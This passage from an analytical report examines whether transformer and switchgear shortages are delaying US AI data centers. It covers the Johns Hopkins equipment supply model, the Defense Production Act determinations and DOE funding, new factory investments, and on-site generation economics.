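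Power lines also cause delays outside the United States. The Australian operator NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts from its forecast for the 2027 financial year after work on the line to its M3 site stalled, according to Second Order's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026).

Few data center delays have been clearly traced to transformers, but that is weak evidence that such delays are rare. Developers have little reason to tell customers and shareholders that they ordered equipment too late, and a developer that moves its whole schedule back to fit a delivery date may never report a delay. Still, anyone who attributes several gigawatts of delay to transformers should be able to name some of the sites.

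### Whether equipment limits the growth of AI

SemiAnalysis makes the most detailed case that the shortage has not held back serious projects. Over the six months to June 2026, it changed its forecast by only about 1% for the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026, and by less than 5% for colocation (data centers whose owners rent space to others). If half of the year's capacity were being delayed, these forecasts should have fallen sharply.

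Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline counted many projects that were never likely to open in 2026. They conclude from satellite images that two companies had more than 5 GW under construction. They also describe a site in San Marcos, Texas, where the developer Cloudburst planned 1.2 GW in total but only 50 MW in 2026. Some public estimates list the whole 1.2 GW as due that year. That error equals a tenth of Bloomberg's US total, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't show that Sightline made it. In April the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 GW from large customers, nearly five times the state's record demand.

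Speculative projects like these rarely reach the stage of ordering a transformer, so their cancellation is weak evidence about supply. On this account, the serious projects ordered early. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and has a reason to attack a rival's, but its satellite evidence and the gaps in Sightline's count support the conclusion that the "half" figure is not a good measure of delays to projects that were well underway.

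Stable forecasts show that forecasters largely anticipated the waits for equipment, but those waits may still be delaying data centers. Suppose a forecaster expects a site to open in 2028 because its transformer arrives that year. If the site opens in 2028, the forecast records no delay, even though the developer would have opened in 2027 with a transformer in hand. To measure how much the waits slow AI, one would have to know what developers would have built if they could get the equipment in a few months.

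The same SemiAnalysis article gives evidence that the waits matter, including quoted lead times of three to five years for the bushings of one maker's tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage ratio. Large manufacturers such as Hitachi Energy and GE Vernova are booked three to four years ahead on their main lines, although conditions have stabilized somewhat. The advance payments that reserve factory slots shut out developers with less money. Webhosting.today similarly argues that the delays fall mostly on smaller operators, because the largest cloud companies bought ahead. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW, according to CFA UK's summary of BloombergNEF research.

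Other reports say electricity does limit AI, but their evidence is mostly about the grid as a whole. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) argues that the United States has the chips and the money but lacks connected electricity where it is needed. It notes that a new power plant in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia, took under two years from application to operation in 2008 and more than eight in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid constraints are delaying projects in both the United States and Europe.

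Long waits for grid connections weaken the case that transformers in particular are delaying data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. A transformer with a lead time of two or three years is unlikely to decide the opening date of a data center that has to wait that long. It is more likely to do so where a line already has spare capacity, or where the developer avoids the queue by building its own power plant, which may itself need a step-up transformer. Wang found that projects with on-site or mixed supply made up under 10% of all projects but nearly half of the announced capacity. Transformer and switchgear shortages could therefore matter more as developers turn away from the grid, although gas turbines and pipelines may delay the same sites for longer.

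### A model of shortages to 2030

A Johns Hopkins University study, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), forecasts the equipment shortage by modeling how much equipment the United States will need each year to 2030 and how much manufacturers could make with the available materials. It covers transformers, UPS units, and the inverters and converters that connect solar farms, wind farms, batteries and car chargers.

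On the demand side, they added the equipment needed for new power plants and new loads to the equipment needed to replace old units. A lifetime curve gives the share of units that have failed by age *t*:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

Here α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. For transformers, the study's main values are α = 49.6 years and β = 4.6, which means half fail by about age 46. Half of UPS units fail by about age 9, so even data centers that have stopped growing have to keep buying them.

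Yao and Dvorkin used tables of international production and trade to estimate the supply of copper, steel and other material to the makers of this equipment. They then converted equipment capacity into tons of material. A data center transformer uses about 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, or 1,000 MVA), compared with 66 tons for a grid transformer. When materials run short, the model first allocates them to meet the same share of need for every type of equipment, where possible. Any remaining material goes first to grid transformers, then to power plant equipment, and last to data centers and car chargers.

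In the baseline, shortages begin in 2027, when total need nearly doubles in a year from 254 to 504 GVA and copper runs out. Data center transformers are then 49.5% short and data center UPS units 64.8% short, while the supply of grid transformers is still sufficient. By 2030, the size of the shortages depends heavily on the scenario.

| Scenario | Shortfall in all equipment, 2030 | Shortfall in grid transformers, 2030 |
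|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | 16.0% | none |
| High growth | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth, with 10% less need for transformers | 22.3% | 5.0% |
| High growth, with trade disruption | 36.2% | 25.0% |

The trade disruption cuts supplies of materials from countries outside a group of US allies and other partners by 70%. The reduced need for transformers is based on the assumption that utilities use sensors and weather data to run existing units closer to their real limits.

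The press reports *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) and *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) misread the study's main result as a shortage of nearly 15% in transformers and up to 30% in *other* equipment. The study's 28.5% figure includes grid transformers. Excluding those transformers, the high-growth scenario requires about 208 GVA of equipment in 2030, of which about 162 GVA (78%) would go unmet.

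Both articles also report that data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the shortage. Yet the equipment installed at data centers and car chargers makes up only about 15% of the high-growth shortfall in 2030. The two-thirds figure may include grid equipment that utilities need to serve data centers, or it may refer to an earlier year.

The model's clearest weakness is that it shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, although buyers were already waiting more than two years for power transformers. It uses material supply as a proxy for factory capacity, which leaves out the workers, test bays and specialized parts that limit production today. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that real supply could be tighter for this reason. The model also leaves out recycling, stockpiles and buyers' responses to higher prices, which could ease the shortage. Its 2030 shortfall under high growth is 28.5%, but this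 ranges from 21.4% to 36.7% depending on the share of materials that goes to this equipment.

The 49.5% figure for data center transformers calls for particular caution because the model allocates transformers to data centers last. Dvorkin expects the opposite, and told reporters that transformers will go first to whoever pays the highest premium. Utilities will then have to compete with data center companies that can afford to pay for speed. In that case, data centers would fare better than the model predicts, while utilities and power plants would fare worse. Data centers could still open late, however, if the utilities they depend on cannot get transformers.

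## What governments, manufacturers and developers have done

The largest new American transformer plants will probably not start production until 2028 or 2029. Until then, most responses to the shortage either change who gets equipment first or get more use out of existing equipment. Federal money has so far done little to increase transformer output.

### Federal powers and the money behind them

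On June 6, 2022, President Biden declared transformers and grid components essential to national defense (*Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, Federal Register, 2022). He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government prioritize orders and finance production. The order allowed the Department of Energy (DOE) to support transformer factories but gave it no money to do so.

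The Department of Energy later asked for public comment on using this authority for transformers. It planned to spend $250 million on heat pumps, which Biden had covered in a separate order the same day. In November 2022, utilities and builders asked Congress for $1 billion for distribution transformers in a letter released by the home builders' association (NAHB, 2022). The American Public Power Association's *Critical Electric Infrastructure and Supply Chain Constraints* (2024) shows that public utilities were still asking for money in June 2024.

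President Trump issued a broader determination on April 20, 2026. *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026) covers transformers, substations, high-voltage breakers, protective relays, core steel and manufacturing tools. DOE may buy equipment, commit to future purchases or finance production. Purchase commitments could matter most, because a manufacturer that fears a collapse in demand might build a plant if the government promised to buy part of its output.

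In March 2026, an executive order also let DOE use Title I of the act, which can work faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that Title I lets the government require manufacturers to fill certain orders first, such as domestic orders ahead of exports. This could shorten the wait for some buyers within months, but others would have to wait longer.

The April determination did not come with new funding either. The Federation of American Scientists identifies $1 billion that Congress had already appropriated for the Defense Production Act, though a Pentagon deal with the rare-earth company MP Materials may have used some of it. The Pentagon requested another $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly all of which would need a separate budget law. Congress also gave DOE $375 million for fiscal 2026 to strengthen the supply chain for transformers and other grid components.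 But Congress did not appropriate that money for the Defense Production Act, so DOE can probably use it only for supporting work, such as analysis, when it acts under that law.

In April, ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* reported that DOE had yet to name projects or funding. The projects DOE has since announced under the act include several that add no transformer output:

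- Up to $50 million will help raise the capacity of existing power lines in Virginia and West Virginia by about 290 MW, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026). The project will take four years.
- A second high-voltage link will connect two regions of Alaska, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026).
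- Coal plants and a terminal appear in the Department of Energy's *Defense Production Act Title III Project Selections*.

Two larger sums will go to grid improvements and a steel mill rather than to transformers. *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (Levy and Daly, 2026) reports that almost $2 billion will go to 31 projects that get more out of the existing grid. The Department of Energy (DOE) expects them to provide more than 23 GW. Another $500 million will help modernize Cleveland-Cliffs' steel mill in Middletown, Ohio, but the company makes grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) at a different plant. *Energy Department Announces $500 Million Award to Revitalize American Steelmaking* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists Middletown's customers as steel distributors and makers of cars, heating and cooling equipment, and appliances.

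The most relevant funding offer is Grid SCALED, a $237 million program that the Department of Energy announced on October 30, 2026 (*Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Up to $50 million will support the refurbishment and reuse of grid equipment, and up to $187 million will support alternative materials and parts made in the United States. Refurbishment could help sooner, since a rebuilt transformer can often keep its core and tank, while new materials and parts need testing before manufacturers can rely on them.

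Neither part is likely to help quickly. In December 2024, DOE chose nine projects for an earlier transformer prototype program, with over $20 million in funding. In April 2026, Pereira said they were still in award negotiations. A change of administration may have slowed that program, but even a faster one would take many months to choose projects and sign contracts.

Congress could subsidize production. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* describes two bills, S. 448 and H.R. 4128, that would extend a manufacturing tax credit worth 10% of production costs to distribution transformers. The government could also set a yearly quota and buy any transformers in it that the market does not. That would protect manufacturers from a fall in demand and give the country a reserve. Both ideas target distribution transformers, so they would help with padmount units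 more than with the large units that have the longest waits.

### The efficiency rule

DOE's 2024 efficiency rule takes effect in 2029. It lets about three-quarters of distribution transformers keep GOES cores and moves the rest to amorphous steel. The Department of Energy (2026) reopened the rule in June, asking whether it harms national security, domestic manufacturing or the supply of materials. *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns* (Walton, 2026) reports that utilities broadly opposed changing it. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported the rule but wanted more flexibility on the deadline. *DOE Reevaluates Biden-Era Efficiency Rules for Distribution Transformers* (Laezman, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Hitachi Energy wanted DOE to suspend the rule.

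Suspending the rule would spare factories from having to redesign their products while orders are high. Keeping it could free some GOES for large transformers, but only if amorphous steel producers expand in time. Meanwhile, manufacturers can't sensibly buy machinery for one type of core while DOE may still change the requirement.

### New factories

Manufacturers are spending far more on new capacity than DOE has offered. Industrial Info Resources' *Investments in U.S. Transformer Manufacturing Aim to Meet Surging Demand* puts the U.S. transformer factory projects it tracks at about $2 billion, more than eight times DOE's Grid SCALED offer.

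| Expansion | Product | Investment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy, Pennsylvania | High-voltage switchgear and breakers | $60 million | Announced September 2024 |
| Hitachi Energy, Tennessee | Transformer bushings | $100 million | Announced 2025 |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | Large power transformers | $457 million | Construction began June 2026 |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | Power transformers of 10 to 160 MVA | $528 million | Production from 2029 |
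| GE Vernova, Louisiana | Transformers | $34.5 million | Announced November 2026 |

Hitachi Energy (2026) calls the Virginia plant the country's largest for large power transformers. Walton (2026), in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*, reports that the Mississippi plant will make units for voltages up to 230 kV. That range includes the 120 MVA, 230 kV transformers in the earlier example of a 300 MW campus. 吳 (2026), in *日立能源豪擲逾 5 億美元 美國最大投資落腳密西西比州*, reports that construction there will start in late 2026 and production in 2029. If the Virginia plant takes about as long, it will start producing in 2028 or 2029.

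Hitachi Energy also has to find workers. Its expansion will more than double the workforce at its Mississippi factory, adding 654 jobs to the existing 475, according to the Mississippi Business Journal's *Hitachi Energy Expands With $528 Million Investment in Copiah Co* (2026). Training workers in this industry takes a long time.

Smaller investments in parts and switchgear may do more per dollar to ease the shortages. T&D World's *Hitachi Energy Commits $450M+ to New Virginia Transformer Factory* reports the bushing expansion in Tennessee. A single missing bushing can delay a whole transformer, so more bushings could raise output at factories that have spare labor and test capacity. Hitachi Energy (2024) expects the Pennsylvania expansion to double its capacity to produce high-voltage switchgear and breakers. *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity*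 (Lutz, 2026) reports a similarly modest project.

In 2024, Cleveland-Cliffs announced a $150 million distribution transformer plant at its closed mill in Weirton, West Virginia. It dropped the plan in 2025, when waits for many transformers were still long. High prices today don't guarantee that a plant will pay for itself over the decades it needs to operate.

The risk of overcapacity is greatest for equipment whose demand depends on a construction boom. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of generator step-up transformers to shrink by about 80% by 2030, a year after the Mississippi plant is due to open. If AI construction also slows, new factories could compete for fewer orders. Utilities will still need to replace old transformers, which gives factories some protection, especially those that can make both utility and data center units.

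### Ordering earlier and buying differently

Developers can't wait for new factories, so many pay a deposit to reserve a place in a manufacturer's production schedule and supply the final design later. A company with several sites can then send the transformer to whichever is ready first.

Reservations increase a factory's output only if the deposits or long-term commitments persuade the manufacturer to expand. Without expansion, they delay other buyers. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and gives a new customer its next 40 slots, every buyer behind that customer waits 40/100 of a year longer, or nearly five months.

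Imports add to supply and already account for most power transformers, but they now carry more legal risk. An executive order of August 26, 2026 restricts foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid when it has links to certain foreign entities and poses a security risk. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) puts the deadline for DOE's detailed rules at around December 24. Until DOE publishes them, a developer may not know whether it can install a transformer it has already ordered.

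Refurbished transformers avoid much of the factory queue. In *Critical Infrastructure and Supply Chain Constraints* (2022), the American Public Power Association reported that utilities were rebuilding old units and moving underused ones to create spares, which it called last-ditch efforts. A data center that uses an old transformer needs one with the right voltage, capacity and impedance, and the supply of suitable units is limited.

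Standard designs could help more in the long run. Pereira describes DOE work to classify distribution transformers and identify which configurations can replace each other. If buyers accept fewer designs, factories spend less time on engineering and retooling, and they can sell units from a canceled order to another customer. Standardization requires no new factories, but utilities have to change specifications they have used for decades.

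### Getting more from existing transformers

Heat limits how much current a transformer can carry. Current warms the windings, and their paper insulation ages roughly twice as fast for every 6 or 7°C increase at the hottest point. Manufacturers calculate a transformer's rating for specified air temperatures, so it can carry more current on a cold day without exceeding its temperature limit.

Sensors let operators use that margin. They measure load, oil temperature and weather, and software estimates the temperature of the hottest part of the winding. The operator can then raise the load limit when conditions are favorable and lower it when they are not. Utilities can install these systems much faster than they can get a new transformer.

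In the Johns Hopkins model, the 2030 shortfall of grid transformers drops from 14.5% to 5.0%, mostly because the model assumes that sensors reduce need by 10%. If need is 100 and supply is 85.5, the shortfall is 14.5%. If need falls to 90, the shortfall is 4.5, or 5.0% of the reduced need. The result shows how much a 10% reduction in need would shrink the shortfall, but not that utilities can achieve that reduction.

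AI data centers may also limit the saving. Ordinary loads fall at night, which gives a transformer time to cool. A campus that trains AI models draws nearly constant power, and its cooling plant works hardest in hot weather, when the transformer has the least spare capacity. Sensors are therefore more useful on transformers that serve a mix of customers than on a data center's own substation.

### Building power plants on site

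On-site generation lets a developer start before the utility can provide a full grid connection. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares a grid connection with three off-grid ways to power a campus: natural gas, solar with batteries using alternating current, and solar with batteries using direct current.

They add the value of lost computing to the usual cost of electricity:

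adjusted cost = present value of (construction + operation + lost computing) / present value of electricity delivered

They value computing at $2.40 per hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, its market rental price. A campus with 100,000 of these chips needs a supply of about 131 MW. Each year of waiting costs it

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = about $2.1 billion

or $175 million a month. Spread over the electricity the campus would use in 25 years, one year of delay adds nearly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour by a rough calculation. That is several times the price of industrial electricity in much of the country, so an expensive supply that arrives early can cost less overall than a cheap one that arrives late.

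The study assumes that solar and batteries take two years to build, gas plants about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years depending on the state. The grid is generally cheapest if the value of lost computing is left out. Once that value is included, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85% of US locations and the grid in the other 15%. If developers can build gas plants in three years, solar is cheapest in about 56% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

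Those percentages depend heavily on the construction times. Newkirk and colleagues estimate grid waits from the time power plants spent in connection queues between 2018 and 2023, and waits for data centers may differ. The estimate of lost computing is also an upper one for a developer that can postpone buying its chips or use them elsewhere. But in the median location, direct-current solar beats the grid once an hour of chip time is worth more than $1.61, which is below the $2.40 used in the comparison.

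On-site power plants still need electrical equipment. The gas plants in the study generate at 13 to 19 kV. Transformers raise the voltage to 34.5 kV to distribute power across the campus, and others lower it to 480 volts at the data halls. Solar plants that use alternating current need a similar arrangement. A campus that stays off the grid does not need a transmission-voltage substation, but it still has to buy padmount transformers and switchgear. If it connects to the grid later, it will also need the substation.

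A late transformer could also erase solar's speed advantage. The average wait for a step-up transformer in 2025 was about 33 months, nine months longer than the study's timeline for building a solar campus. The smaller units in the study's design may arrive sooner, but a developer that chooses solar for speed still has to order its transformers and switchgear at least as early as its panels.

### Solid-state transformers and direct current

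The direct-current design in the study replaces conventional transformers with power electronics. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the design avoids converting it to alternating current and back. Newkirk and colleagues find that the design lowers the lifetime cost of energy by 18% on average, compared with solar plants that use alternating current.

Deployment is far behind these designs. Newkirk and colleagues cite pilot data centers in the United States, Japan and Europe that run entirely on direct current. Solid-state transformers were among the technologies eligible for the DOE prototype program that was still negotiating awards in April 2026. Neither the pilots nor the program is evidence that manufacturers can supply hundreds of megawatts of this equipment soon.

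Switchgear is one of the obstacles to using direct current. Alternating current on a 60-hertz grid falls to zero 120 times a second, which helps a breaker extinguish the electric arc that forms when its contacts separate. Direct current doesn't regularly fall to zero, so breakers need other ways to extinguish the arc. The study's design divides each hall of about 30 MW into blocks of about 2 MW, partly because available protective devices can interrupt only a limited fault current.

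Solid-state transformers would replace padmount units, not substation transformers, so they are unlikely to shorten the longest waits this decade. They could still matter by 2030 if the padmount shortage grows as Wood Mackenzie expects.

### Do data centers outbid small utilities?

Data center companies can afford to pay much more for early delivery than a small utility can. At the rental price Newkirk and colleagues used, a campus with 100,000 chips loses about $5.8 million for every day it waits. A 211 MVA step-up transformer cost almost $3 million in 2024, so paying double would be worthwhile if it arrived even one day sooner. A town utility has to recover the same premium from its customers, and many public utilities have to buy through competitive bidding, which makes it hard to reserve a slot years ahead.

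Small utilities also have little protection if other buyers take more of the supply. The American Public Power Association asked utilities what would happen if manufacturers exported more. Switchgear and distribution transformers were among the items that utilities without current supply problems most often expected to run short within a year. Rising orders from data centers could have much the same effect, since they would also leave fewer units for utilities.

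Hyperscalers' purchases of padmount transformers in 2025 were a small fraction of the national shortfall, which is a good argument that data centers have so far been too small a customer to explain the shortage. The argument will be weaker if those purchases grow as fast as Wood Mackenzie expects.

Another reply is that data center money pays for factories that will eventually serve everyone. The new plants partly support this, and utilities could benefit greatly if AI demand falls after they open. But a factory that opens in 2029 can't supply a utility that needs a transformer in 2027. Until new factories open, the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to move essential utility orders ahead, although this would delay some data centers.
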